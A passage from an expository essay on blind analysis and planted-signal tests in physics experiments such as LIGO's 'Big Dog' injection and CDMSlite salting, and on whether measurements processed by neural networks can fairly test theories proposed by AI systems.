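3. Train and tune the network on simulations or on data from outside the hidden region, and test it on examples that it has not seen.
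4. Freeze the weights, the software, the selection thresholds and the criteria for unblinding.
5. Test the frozen analysis on visible data near the hidden region. If it fails, return to step 3 while the answer is still hidden.
6. Unblind, run the frozen analysis once and report the result. Label any later change, and publish the original result beside the new one.

Step 4 also requires the team to decide how many failures to expect by chance. *Lensing Without Borders* (2025) set its limit at three standard deviations and calculated that noise alone would produce a failure in one set of 60 tests about 10 per cent of the time. Its rules also required the team to highlight any analysis it added after unblinding.

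Williamson, Makinen and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, developed a weak-lensing analysis blind, using trained networks. They trained the first set of networks on 9,264 simulated sky maps to compress roughly ten million numbers into seven. They then used another 3,088 maps, which had not been used to train the first set, to train and check a second set that learned how the seven numbers depend on the properties of the universe. They validated the analysis with three kinds of test.

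After unblinding, the researchers made small changes to the algorithm. They repeated their validation on both versions and found only marginal differences, except in the test of whether the stated uncertainties contain the true value as often as they should. Reporting these changes is useful, but the amended result is no longer strictly blind.

### A pull that the offset leaves in place

Blinding works on the people who make choices, so it can't correct a bias that the network learned in training. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, but a network trained on simulations in which it was usually close to 8. As Williamson and colleagues note, a network trained to minimise squared error converges on the posterior mean, an average that favours values common in training. If the training values have a variance of 7 and the measurement noise has a variance of 3, this average lies 3/(7 + 3),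 or 30 per cent, of the way from the measured value x to 8:

output = x + 0.3(8 − x) = 0.7x + 2.4

If we ignore noise in this measurement, the network outputs 9.4. A program then adds a secret offset of 5, so the analysts see 14.4. They complete their checks, freeze the analysis, subtract the 5 and publish 9.4. If a theory predicts 8, the network has reduced the disagreement from 2 to 1.4, although none of the analysts favoured the theory. Five teams with separate offsets would all make the same error if they used the same network.

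Analysts can detect the pull by changing the input. If they raise x from 10 to 11, the output rises by only 0.7, from 9.4 to 10.1, instead of by 1. An offset hidden in the raw data, like the muon experiment's secret clock frequency, would also reveal the pull. With an offset of 5, the network would receive 15 and return 12.9, and subtracting the offset would leave 7.9. With an offset of 1, the same procedure would leave 9.1. The two results should match, because the true value does not depend on the offset.

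This test does not catch every bias. A network that always reports 0.6 too little also turns 10 into 9.4, but it passes the test because its output rises by exactly 1 when the input rises by 1. To run the test, analysts need to know how a change in the quantity would alter the raw data, which often means relying on a simulation or planting artificial events.

Once they know the pull, they can reverse it: (9.4 − 2.4)/0.7 = 10. The second set of networks used by Williamson and colleagues does something similar by learning which properties of the universe produce which compressed numbers, so a pull in the compression need not bias the final result if the simulations are realistic. The training simulations contained only dark matter, so the team tested the effect of ordinary matter separately and accepted a shift of up to 0.3 standard deviations.

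Blinding keeps analysts' wishes from influencing a result, but it does not remove what the model learned or assumed before the data arrived. Williamson and colleagues, for example, restricted w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, to values between −1 and −1/3. Their analysis could not have found a value below −1, even if the true value were there.

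## Hidden signals: planting known events to test a search

A blind search can still miss every real signal. Physicists can test for this by secretly planting artificial signals in the instrument or its data. Dark-matter researchers call this salting, and gravitational-wave researchers call it blind injection. The best-known example occupied several hundred scientists for six months.

### The Big Dog

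Gravitational waves are ripples in space that slightly change the distances between objects. LIGO looks for them with two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, which use lasers to monitor the distances between mirrors up to 4 kilometres apart. Virgo is a similar detector in Italy. In 2009, before anyone had detected a gravitational wave directly, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations authorised a small team to imitate one in secret.

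Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists, describe in Nautilus how LIGO secretly added fake signals to its data. Only about five people knew the timing and nature of the fakes, and even many senior managers did not. Everyone else knew that the run might contain a few fakes or none. The people who injected the signals recorded them in data channels that the others had promised not to open. LIGO also injects signals openly to test its equipment, and keeps a careful public record of them so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

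On 16 September 2010, a signal arrived that rose in pitch like the "chirp" expected from two stars or black holes spiralling together. The injectors had produced it by using magnetic fields to move the mirrors about a billionth of a billionth of a metre. An alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. He and eight colleagues discussed the signal for half an hour, then sent robotic telescopes to look for its source. The source seemed to lie in the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed the signal "the Big Dog".

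*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) explains how the analysts estimated the chance that the candidate event was noise. The search compared the data with calculated waveforms and required matching signals in at least two detectors. To find out how often noise alone would match, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. If the shift is longer than a wave takes to travel between the sites, a real wave cannot appear in both at once, so any matches are accidental.

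The first 100 shifts produced nothing as loud in the same range of masses, but 100 shifts were only enough to show that such accidents happened less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried shifts of every possible multiple of five seconds on four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years. They found five accidental matches at least as loud as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. The search had six categories of event, each with its own chance of a false alarm, so the overall rate was about one in 7,000 years. For the 0.47 years of usable data, the probability of such a false alarm was about 0.47/7,000, or 7 in 100,000.

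All five accidental matches combined the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the analysts excluded eight seconds around the event, no accidental match was as loud as the Big Dog. They used the less impressive estimate, which included the event.

The collaborations wrote a paper with "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves" in its title. Kanner and Weinstein recall colleagues arguing at length over whether the title should claim a detection or only evidence. They think the possibility of a fake made everyone more careful, because it gave enthusiasts a reason to doubt the signal while sceptics still had to consider that it might be real.

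On 14 March 2011, about 300 scientists met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. They voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope he had carried for more than six months and revealed that the signal was an injection.

### Faults in the test and in the searches

The analysts had found the signal but misidentified its source. They had reported two black holes, but according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the injectors had simulated a neutron star merging with a black hole, far from Canis Major. Within hours, the collaboration traced the discrepancies to two bugs in the injection software. The software had used an outdated waveform model, and it had reversed the sign of the signal in one detector, so the mirror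 moved in the wrong direction.

The sign error made the signal appear to come from a different part of the sky, so the telescopes were pointed at the wrong place. The search still detected the signal because it required the masses and arrival times measured at the detectors to agree, but not the signs. Once the analysts allowed for both bugs, they recovered the correct properties. If they had compared only the time of the event with the contents of the envelope, they would have counted the test as a complete success and might have missed the bugs.

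Some other searches of the same data failed. In his slides *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, Hayama (2011) reports that a burst of noise at Livingston nine seconds before the signal caused two analyses to miss it. One of them showed the chirp clearly once its users knew where to look. Another search, designed for short bursts of any shape, estimated that noise would produce such an event once every 3.3 years, but its threshold was once every eight years. The injectors had also planted a signal like that of a spinning neutron star but lasting only about 20 days. Existing searches for such stars could not detect so short a signal without changes, but a more focused follow-up did.

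*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier injection that tested a different weakness. The planted merger fell in a period the team had flagged for seismic noise at Livingston. The team thought it would probably have pursued the event anyway and ruled out the seismic noise as its cause. A simulated signal added to clean noise would not have tested how the team handled an event in flagged data.

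Hidden injections can also make a real discovery harder to believe. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, no blind-injection team was active. Scientists still checked the secret channel and dozens of others for traces of a fake. Evans (2015) considered whether someone could have added a signal to the digital controls without recording it in the envelope. A team that plants signals therefore needs a complete and secure record of them to be sure which signals are real.

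### Salting a dark-matter search

CDMSlite looked for dark matter particles striking a 600-gram germanium crystal in an underground laboratory in Minnesota. Because instrument noise was common and changed over time, the analysts wanted to see all their data while they developed the cuts, the rules for rejecting unwanted events. So they had a program replace some recorded events with artificial ones that resembled dark matter, instead of using a hidden box (Agnese, Aralis and colleagues, 2018, *Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit*).

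The analysts knew the procedure but not three numbers that the program drew at random. One was the number of salt events, between 280 and 840. The other two, C and D, determined how their energies E were distributed:

P(E) ∝ C + (1/D) exp(−E/D)

The exponential part imitates dark matter, which would mostly produce low-energy events. The constant spreads some salt over the whole range, up to 5 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The program drew 393 events, with C = 0.70 and D = 1.30, which made the distribution fairly even.

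Each artificial pulse combined noise recorded during the run with two standard pulse shapes, one slow and one fast. The program scaled the shapes to match a calibration event of similar energy. Before the salted data went to the analysts, an experienced volunteer compared the artificial pulses with real events. Whenever the volunteer found a problem, the team fixed it and restarted the procedure. The volunteer then took no further part in the analysis.

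After the cuts, the signal region contained 105 salt events and 401 real ones. An analyst who noticed an excess of low-energy events could not have known whether the excess was dark matter or salt. The ratio of 105 to 393 isn't the search's recovery rate for dark matter, because the signal region ended at 2 keV and much of the salt had higher energies.

Once the team had fixed all the cuts, it removed the salt, restored the original events and made the final fit, which showed no sign of dark matter. The team had replaced events instead of only adding salt because the data format numbers events in sequence. Replacing them also discouraged analysts from designing a cut around particular awkward events, because they knew that events they had not seen would return at the end.

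### Where the signal enters

CDMSlite's salt replaced the stored pulses of events that had already triggered the detector, so it tested the cuts but not the crystal, the sensors or the trigger. HAYSTAC, an experiment at Yale, can test more of its equipment because it injects the signal into the apparatus.

HAYSTAC looks for axions, hypothetical dark matter particles that could turn into microwaves inside a metal cavity in a strong magnetic field. The expected signal has a power of around 10⁻²⁴ watts. In *An improved synthetic signal injection routine*, Zhu, Jewell and colleagues (2023) imitate this signal with a generator that sends microwaves into the cavity through a small port. The generator hops between thousands of frequencies, chosen at random from the narrow range that axions in our galaxy should produce.

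The artificial signal passes through the cavity, the receiver's amplifiers and the digitiser before reaching the analysis. It bypasses the squeezer, a device that reduces quantum noise, and it cannot test whether axions turn into microwaves. In a 12-hour test, the injected power was about 39 times what a standard axion theory predicts, and the signal was detected at 17.6 times the noise. The researchers knew about the injection, so this was a demonstration rather than a blind test. They propose the method as a basis for blinding and salting axion searches.

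TESSERACT, a newer dark-matter experiment, plants its signals at a stage between these two. In *First Limits on Light Dark Matter Interactions*, Bui, Chang and colleagues (2025) added artificial pulses to the continuous recording from a small silicon detector before their software picked out events. They used the salt to measure efficiency and blinded the analysis separately, by hiding every other 15-minute period. Some of the planted pulses had only a quarter of the energy needed to trigger the software. Noise can occasionally lift such a pulse above the threshold. Salting the continuous recording measures how often this happens, which is not possible when salting stored events, as CDMSlite did.

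| Experiment | Where the signal enters | What it tests | What it bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO and Virgo | Mirrors | Detector response, electronics, search and human review | The passage of a real gravitational wave |
| HAYSTAC | Microwave cavity | Cavity, amplifiers, digitiser and analysis | Conversion of axions, and the squeezer |
| TESSERACT | Continuous recording | Trigger software, cuts and energy estimates | Silicon, sensors and electronics |
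| CDMSlite | Stored pulses | Cuts | Germanium, sensors and trigger |

An injection into the apparatus tests more, but it uses up observing time and can't be undone. LIGO had to discard the data around the Big Dog, whereas CDMSlite recovered the events it had replaced. HAYSTAC has to switch its injection off during noise calibrations because the extra power would distort them.

### Contests with hidden answers

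Public contests have tested trained searches in a similar way. The LHC Olympics 2020 gave teams three "black boxes", each containing about a million simulated collisions. In the first, roughly 800 collisions involved a new particle, and at least one team found it without knowing what to look for. The second box contained no new particle, so any claimed discovery would have been false. In the third, a new particle decayed in two ways, so a search for only one kind of decay would miss part of the signal.

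The first Machine Learning Gravitational-Wave Search Mock Data Challenge, published in 2022, measured false alarms more precisely. Six searches, four of which used machine learning, analysed a month of data that the entrants had not seen. The organisers compared how far away each search could detect merging black holes when allowed one false alarm a month. The best machine-learning search reached up to 95 per cent as far as conventional template searches in simulated Gaussian noise, and 70 per cent as far in real detector noise. If black holes are spread evenly through space, the number within range grows with the cube of the distance, so the machine-learning search would find about 86 per cent as many mergers in simulated noise and 34 per cent as many in real noise.

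Those results are now out of date. In 2025, Narenraju Nagarajan and Christopher Messenger reported that their network, Sage, detected about 11 per cent more of the challenge's signals in real noise than a standard template search did, at the same false-alarm rate. But the challenge data were no longer secret, so this was not a blind test, unlike the original contest.

Cryo-EM researchers have also held contests with withheld answers. For a challenge whose results appeared in 2025, the Flatiron Institute asked teams to reconstruct the changing shapes of the protein thyroglobulin from two sets of images, one real and one simulated from shapes that only the organisers knew. The Chan Zuckerberg Imaging Institute took an approach closer to HAYSTAC's in a contest that ended the same year. It added known proteins to a sample, took three-dimensional images of it, and asked teams to locate the proteins.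 These images contained the microscope's real noise and distortions, but the organisers had to work out the correct positions from the images, so those positions were less certain than they would be in a simulation.

### How many planted signals are enough

If a search recovers each planted signal with probability p, it recovers all n signals with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. A search with a true recovery rate of 95 per cent or lower therefore has less than a 5 per cent chance of recovering all 59. If a search does recover all 59, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its recovery rate is above 95 per cent. After n recoveries without a miss, the lower limit on the rate at this confidence is 0.05^(1/n).

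| Signals planted and recovered | Lower limit on recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single injection such as the Big Dog can reveal faults in procedures and software, but by this measure recovering it shows only that the recovery rate is above 5 per cent. If a search misses one of 59 signals, the limit falls to about 92 per cent, and the team would need to recover 92 of 93 to support a rate of 95 per cent.

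The calculation applies only to signals like those planted. Suppose 50 of the 59 were loud and nine were faint. Recovering all of them supports a recovery rate of 95 per cent for that mixture, but only 72 per cent for the faint signals alone. A team interested mainly in faint signals should therefore plant 59 faint ones.

To measure false detections, a team needs runs that contain no signal. If the search makes a false claim in a fraction f of such runs, it makes none in N runs with probability (1 − f)^N. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the upper limit on f at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/N for large N because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A hundred empty runs without a false claim therefore limit the false-claim rate to about 3 per cent. The LHC Olympics had only one empty box, so a method that correctly claimed nothing there could still have had a false-claim rate of up to 95 per cent.

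Time shifts let LIGO easily make empty runs from real noise. With the Big Dog left out, the analysts had the equivalent of 200,000 years of empty runs and no accidental match as loud. If these years were independent, the rate of such matches would be below 3 in 200,000 years, or one in about 67,000. But they all came from the same four months of data, so a loud noise at one site can recur in many shifts, as the Big Dog's signal at Hanford did. The formula also assumes that the empty runs resemble the real data. A search that makes no false claims in simulated noise may make many in real noise, which contains sudden glitches.

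### When a network recognises the salt

A network can score well on planted signals by detecting something that only planted signals have. HAYSTAC's generator stays on each frequency for 5 milliseconds, sends about 35 frequencies, and then pauses for a few seconds while it receives the next list, so the signal is on only about 4.8 per cent of the time. The standard analysis averages over hours, so the pauses hardly matter. But a network trained on planted signals in the raw recording could learn to detect the pauses. It would then find the planted signals easily and might miss a real axion signal, which has no pauses.

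CDMSlite's procedure could leave subtler traces, because the program replaced each event's waveform but kept its original timestamp. If the new noise came from a different moment in the run, a network given both the waveform and the timestamp could learn to detect the mismatch. LIGO recorded its injections in hidden channels that Kanner's colleagues had promised not to look at, but a network trained on every available channel would receive that record as input. Teams that use trained searches therefore need to remove such channels from the data.

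A team can check for these traits by training a separate network to distinguish salt from real calibration events of the same energy. If the two are indistinguishable, the network will be right about half the time. On 2,000 new events, half of them salt, chance would rarely move the score by more than 2 or 3 percentage points, so a score of 60 per cent would reveal a difference. CDMSlite's volunteer made the same comparison by eye, but a network can pick up patterns that a person would overlook. A score of 50 per cent is weaker evidence that the two are the same, because a larger network or more training examples might still find a difference.

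As another check, the team can run sham injections, in which the injection equipment operates as usual but the signal's power is zero. A search that reports a signal more often during these periods than during ordinary empty periods must be responding to the equipment. The team can also freeze the search network before planting the final set of signals, so that the network cannot learn their peculiarities.

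### When salt and training data share a simulator

Planted signals can also look completely natural and still be too easy for the network to find, if they come from the simulator that produced its training examples. The test then cannot show how the network would treat a real signal that differs from the simulation.

CDMSlite came close to this situation. To reject noise at low energies, the team trained boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules, on examples of noise and simulated good pulses. Both the simulated pulses and the salt combined recorded noise with the same slow and fast pulse shapes. The team also used simulated pulses to calculate what share of dark matter events the cuts would keep. If dark matter produced pulses of another shape, the cuts could reject them while accepting the salt, and the calculated share would be too high. This probably matters little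 for CDMSlite, because its pulse shapes came from averages of real pulses in the crystal. The danger is greater when nobody has observed the signal and the simulator is the only source of examples.

The Big Dog was, by accident, a better test in this respect. Hayama notes that the injection software used a cruder approximation to Einstein's equations than the search's templates did. The search still found the signal, which is good evidence that it could tolerate a moderate error in the theory. It was less tolerant in identifying the source, because the outdated waveform helped make a neutron star look like a black hole.

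A team can deliberately introduce such differences by planting signals from a second simulator, written by different people with different approximations. It should report the results for each simulator separately. If a network recovers 59 of 59 signals from the simulator it was trained on and 40 of 59 from another, the combined rate is 84 per cent, even though the network misses about a third of the unfamiliar signals. The team can also stretch or distort the signals by increasing amounts to find where recovery begins to fail.

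Two simulators may share a mistaken assumption, so it helps to include signals that no simulator produced. In a particle detector, these can be known particles or radiation from a calibration source. In cryo-EM, they can be well-studied proteins added to the sample. The network must not have trained on the same kind of example. Physicists can also plant signals that follow no theory, such as bursts of random shape and length. A search trained on black-hole mergers may be good at finding mergers but miss most of these bursts. If such a search finds nothing, physicists cannot conclude that the data contain no other kind of signal.

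## Whether AI-processed measurements can test an AI system's theory

A team can plant signals to measure how often its instrument shows a feature that exists and how often it shows one that doesn't. Those two rates determine how much a result should change anyone's belief in a theory, including one that an AI system proposed.

Suppose an AI system trained on an archive of known protein structures predicts that a newly discovered protein has an extra helix. A laboratory tests the prediction by making a cryo-EM map. Before seeing the map, the laboratory's scientists think there is a 50% chance that the helix exists.

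### How far a result should change belief

If an instrument shows the helix 95 per cent of the time when it exists and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. When the instrument shows the helix, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it exists by this ratio. Even odds become 19 to 1, so the probability rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

Now suppose the laboratory cleans the map with a network trained on the same archive as the AI system. Both have learned that proteins of this kind usually have a helix there, so the network draws one 60 per cent of the time when the protein has none. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.58, and belief rises only to 61 per cent, even though the helix in the map looks just as convincing as before.

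| Instrument | Shows helix if present | Shows helix if absent | Belief if helix appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Network that expects a helix | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Network that expects no helix | 50% | 1% | 98% | 34% |

The network biased towards helices can still produce strong evidence against the theory. If it shows no helix, belief in the theory falls to 11 per cent, not much higher than the 5 per cent an unbiased instrument would give. But when the theory is wrong, the biased network shows no helix only 40 times in 100, compared with 95 for the unbiased instrument.

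In the last row, the theory departs from the archive, so the network tends to erase the predicted feature. A helix that appears anyway is very strong evidence for the theory, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. In both cases, a result is stronger evidence when it goes against what the network has learned.

The laboratory could also process new images with a second pipeline. If the second is as biased as the first but makes its errors independently, and both show the helix, belief rises to 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.60²), or 71 per cent. Seven such pipelines would all have to agree for belief to pass the 95 per cent that one unbiased instrument provides. If the second pipeline always makes the same errors as the first, belief stays at 61 per cent.

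### The view that every instrument relies on theory

One of three broad positions on whether a learned instrument can provide a real test is that such an instrument raises no new problem, because every instrument relies on theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives the example of taking a patient's temperature. Anyone who trusts the reading relies on claims about how thermometers behave, even if unaware of them.

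The entry cites several philosophers who accept this dependence. Elisabeth Lloyd sees "no pristine separation of model and data". Jim Bogen argues that evidence containing scientists' judgements is often more informative than purer evidence could be. Helen Longino holds that researchers' choices shape even raw data. These remarks are about evidence in general, but applied to neural networks, they suggest that a network is one more set of assumptions, which does harm only where the assumptions are wrong.

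In *Microscopes*, a 1983 book chapter, Ian Hacking denies that theory plays so large a part. He argues that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. Scientists once thought that the field emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules, and they kept trusting its pictures after learning that diffraction produced them. In Hacking's view, microscopists learn through practice to tell artifacts from real structures. Practice helps with obvious artifacts, such as the fringes that some microscopes add around an object, but it helps much less with a false helix that looks like any other helix.

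### Harmless and circular dependence

Even if every instrument relies on theory, it may not rely on the theory that scientists want to test. Franklin (2015) describes comparing the theory of the apparatus with the theory of the phenomenon. If the two are distinct, the apparatus can provide a fair test. For example, a cryo-EM map relies on electron optics, which does not imply that a particular protein has an extra helix.

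A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so using one to test whether substances expand when heated assumes part of the theory being tested. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, call an inference circular if a theoretical assumption is essential to producing a measurement that then serves as evidence for the same assumption. Scientists can break the circle here by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a thermometer of a different kind.

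Overlap between the two theories is necessary for a test to be circular, but not sufficient. Robert Millikan made assumptions about the electron's charge when he measured it with oil drops. As Doboszewski and Elder explain, following the philosopher James Woodward, his experiment could still have shown that charge does not come in fixed units. Circularity depends on whether the assumption prevents a contrary result or makes one very unlikely. In the helix example, the network leaves a 40 per cent chance of a contrary result if the theory is wrong, so the test is weak but still has some value.

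An assumption that is harmless in one study can make another circular. Astronomers who model gas falling into a black hole usually assume that the surrounding space has the shape general relativity predicts. Doboszewski and Elder consider this acceptable for estimating how strongly magnetised the gas is, but a problem for testing relativity. They also argue that independent checks make LIGO's detection of gravitational waves relatively safe from circularity, but that using its estimates of black holes' properties to test relativity is circular without such a check.

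An AI system's theory and a learned instrument may likewise overlap on some claims but not others. The network biased toward a helix could be a good test of whether a drug binds elsewhere on the protein. If it was trained mainly on proteins without drugs, it would tend to remove the drug from its output, so a drug that remained visible would be strong evidence of binding.

### The view that shared learned priors remove the check

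On a more pessimistic view, the usual safeguards fail when a theory and an instrument share an opaque learned prior. Žliobaitė defends part of this view. Calibration may show only how a learned instrument performs on data like those used to calibrate it. When two laboratories with apparently identical instruments disagree, the cause may be different training data rather than experimental error. Agreement is also harder to interpret, because both instruments may share an assumption.

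Žliobaitė thinks methods for explaining a network's output don't solve this problem. They can highlight the parts of an image that influenced a result without establishing that the result is a valid measurement. Žliobaitė still regards calibration and replication as essential, but no longer sufficient. The paper does not cover the case where a theory and an instrument share a prior, so the claim that sharing one removes the check altogether goes beyond the paper.

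The check disappears only if the network shows the helix equally often whether or not it exists. If the network shows the helix less often when none exists, the result still provides some evidence.

Opacity weakens the evidence from a network even when the network rarely makes errors. If the scientists can't tell whether it draws a false helix 5 or 60 per cent of the time, and consider both rates equally likely, they have to assume an average of 32.5 per cent. Seeing the helix then raises their belief in the theory to 75 per cent, instead of the 95 per cent it would reach if they knew the rate was 5 per cent. They can find the true rate by testing the network on known proteins, without understanding its weights.

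These test proteins must be ones for which the AI system wrongly predicted a helix. A network might draw false helices in only 5 per cent of all proteins that lack one, but in 60 per cent of those where the AI system made the same mistake. The 5 per cent rate would be correct for proteins without a helix in general, but anyone who relied on it would greatly overestimate how well the network can test the AI system.

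### The view that reliability depends on the workflow

Rathkopf takes a third position, that scientists can rely on an opaque model if the surrounding workflow controls its errors. He is most concerned about "corrosive" hallucinations, which mislead scientific reasoning and which researchers cannot anticipate. Researchers can manage the errors they do anticipate by correcting for them or by not using the model in those cases.

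His two examples are AlphaFold 3 and GenCast, a weather model. He says AlphaFold 3's training penalises physically implausible structures, such as those with atoms too close together. He argues that the evidence for these physical rules is largely independent of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, so agreement between the two strengthens the predictions. The evidence and the structures are less independent than he suggests, because structural biologists routinely use known bond lengths and angles when they fit atoms to their data.

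Scientists can screen AlphaFold's output by its confidence scores. GenCast instead produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and meteorologists treat a feature with more caution if it appears in only a few. They compare the spread of the forecasts with the typical error:

spread–skill ratio = spread of the forecasts / error of their average

If a forecast has a spread of 2 degrees and a typical error of 2 degrees, the ratio of spread to error is 1 and the stated uncertainty is about right. If the typical error is 4 degrees, the ratio is 0.5 and the model is overconfident. Rathkopf reports that GenCast's ratio stayed close to 1 over a range of forecast periods.

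Meteorologists have to measure the error in this ratio against the actual weather. GenCast was trained on ERA5, a record of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations. If meteorologists checked its forecasts only against the filled-in parts of ERA5, a mistake in that physical model could affect both the forecast and the check. The mistake would not affect readings from a rain gauge. Rathkopf's examples therefore support trusting a learned model when something outside it can expose its errors, but they do not show that a second learned model can do this.

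Rathkopf considers an objection based on the work of the philosopher Eamon Duede, who sees AI as a tool for discovery rather than justification. On this view, scientists can tolerate hallucinations in a hypothesis because experiments will test it later. Rathkopf replies that people already have some justification for acting on AlphaFold's predictions and GenCast's forecasts before anyone has checked them.

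The two views are compatible if we separate trust in the AI system from the evidence that the measurement adds. If the system's record justifies 80 per cent confidence in the helix, the biased map raises that to only 86 per cent, so most of the final confidence comes from the system's record. Duede's division of labour also requires an experiment that doesn't repeat the AI system's mistake.

### When an AI output counts as evidence

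Scientists can also mistake an AI system's prediction for a measurement. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn discuss this problem in archaeology, where researchers have built a network called IberianVoxel to complete broken Iberian pots. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more advanced system, AlphaPot, that accurately restores broken pots whose original shape is known. An archaeologist then gives AlphaPot a new fragment, and it returns a complete pot. Is the part AlphaPot added a hypothesis about the pot's shape or evidence of it?

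Khosrowi and Finn argue that a network's output can at least be "higher-order evidence", the philosopher Wendy Parker's term for evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who has never studied the training collection can learn from a restored rim because it reflects the rims in that collection. They also explore a more ambitious claim, that if a network finds patterns no expert can extract from the collection, its output may be new "synthetic evidence" for people who can't find those patterns themselves. They limit the argument to the historical sciences for now.

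Even if we accept the ambitious claim, the restored rim can't provide a new test of a theory based on the same collection. Suppose the collection supports a theory about rims at odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. AlphaPot has learned the same pattern and restores a rim that fits the theory. If an archaeologist counts the rim as a separate find of equal weight, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, even though there is no new evidence for the theory. The restored rim may still help to identify where the fragment came from.

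The distinction matters more when generated data replace laboratory measurements. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, an opinion article in *Patterns*, Burger (2026) considers ten uses of generative AI in the large-scale study of genes, proteins and other molecules, and asks whether an undetected hallucination in each could lead to a false discovery. When a model only suggests hypotheses, such as drug candidates, a hallucination wastes time and money on a failed experiment, but when its output replaces experimental data, the hallucination can become part of the evidence.

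Burger looks for safe ways to use generated data, such as generating examples of ordinary variation for researchers to compare with real patients. He argues that, as long as the generated data are not obviously biased, hallucinations would make these examples more varied, so researchers would miss real effects rather than report false ones.

That condition matters. Suppose a protein averages 100 units in healthy people with a standard deviation of 10, and a patient has 120, two standard deviations above average. If the generated examples have a standard deviation of 20, the patient looks ordinary, as Burger expects. But if the model generates mostly typical people and the standard deviation is only 5, the patient appears four standard deviations above average, and researchers may report an effect that isn't there.

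Burger described a problem closer to that of learned instruments in an interview with Öz (2026) for *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*. He said that hallucinations usually corrupt real data during the long calculation that turns raw signals into biological descriptions, and that investigators would have trouble noticing. The final result then contains some generated data, even though nobody deliberately substituted it for an experiment.

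Spatial transcriptomics measures the activity of genes at different places in a tissue. The measurements have many gaps, which researchers fill using trained models. *From descriptive to generative*, a review of such models, warns that the generated values need independent validation before anyone interprets them as discoveries.

An AI system trained on a tissue atlas might predict that a gene is unusually active at the edge of a tumour. If a laboratory measures the gene at 20 places and a model trained on the same atlas fills in another 80, a careless analyst would count 100 measurements. The calculated uncertainty would be too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, even if the filled-in values were unbiased and as varied as real ones. The laboratory can avoid this by testing the prediction on the 20 measured places alone.

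### Separate training data

A laboratory can start to make a measurement independent of an AI system's theory by using a network trained on different data from the system's. But different training files may still come from the same experiments, as they can for AlphaFold and the map-sharpening networks.

Developers can also retrain a model on the outputs of other models, as in the "cross-distillation" of AlphaFold that Rathkopf describes. He values comparing models as a way to expose biases, but retraining can also pass one model's errors to another that never saw the original data. A laboratory therefore has to trace the sources of the training examples and of any models that helped produce them.

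Even archives with no experiments in common can have the same gap, for example if both contain only proteins that are easy to purify. The laboratory should therefore check whether the networks make the same errors. Suppose two networks each draw a false helix in 60 of 100 known proteins that lack one. If their errors are independent, both should draw a false helix in about 36. If both do so in 55, their agreement that a new protein has a helix raises belief in the helix to only about 62 per cent, hardly more than one network's result would alone.

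A network trained without the relevant proteins may provide a better test even if, as developers may object, it produces worse maps. Suppose that leaving out every related protein reduces the chance of showing a real helix from 95 to 85 per cent, but also reduces the chance of drawing a false one from 60 to 10 per cent. If belief that the helix is real starts at 50 per cent, it rises to 89 per cent when this network shows a helix, compared with 61 per cent when the network trained on the related proteins shows one.

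### Features that the data determine

Training two networks separately does not help if the raw data contain no information about the helix, because their outputs would be guesses, even if independent ones, rather than measurements. Scientists can check for this before the experiment by using the forward model to calculate the raw data with and without the predicted helix, and comparing the difference with the noise.

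If the feature changes a reading by d standard deviations of Gaussian noise, and the reading is exactly what the theory predicts, the likelihood ratio is

exp(d²/2)

For d = 1, the ratio is only 1.65, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 62 per cent. For d = 3, the ratio is 90, which raises the same probability to 99 per cent. If the only question is which of two fully specified structures produced the reading, no network can extract more evidence than this from the reading, even if it produces a sharper picture.

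Scientists rarely know the rest of the structure exactly, so they need a prior to interpret the reading. They can repeat the calculation with different assumptions about the rest and check whether the reading still supports the helix. The forward model also contains theory, but this doesn't undermine the test unless the model includes the claim being tested.

The most interesting predictions often concern details at the limit of what an instrument can record, and this condition excludes them until scientists collect better data. Until then, such details, like the finest detail in PRIMO's image of M87*, can suggest what to look for but cannot serve as a test.

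### Raw signals that others can reanalyse

Keeping the raw signals allows other scientists to find bias in a measurement later, although it does not make the biased measurement independent. They can reprocess the signals with a network or a handwritten prior that nobody had thought of when the experiment took place.

Burger reports that a researcher named Efros has proposed replacing stored experimental data with a generative model trained on them, which would regenerate examples when needed. This would save storage and energy, and Burger sees uses for it in developing software. But if the model had smoothed away an unusual signal, every regenerated data set would lack it too. A scientist who reanalysed these data would be testing the model's summary of the experiment.

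Longino points out that human choices shape the original data too, so even complete raw signals have limits. If a microscopist photographed only the cells that looked interesting, reprocessing the photographs will not reveal what the others looked like.

### A physically different instrument

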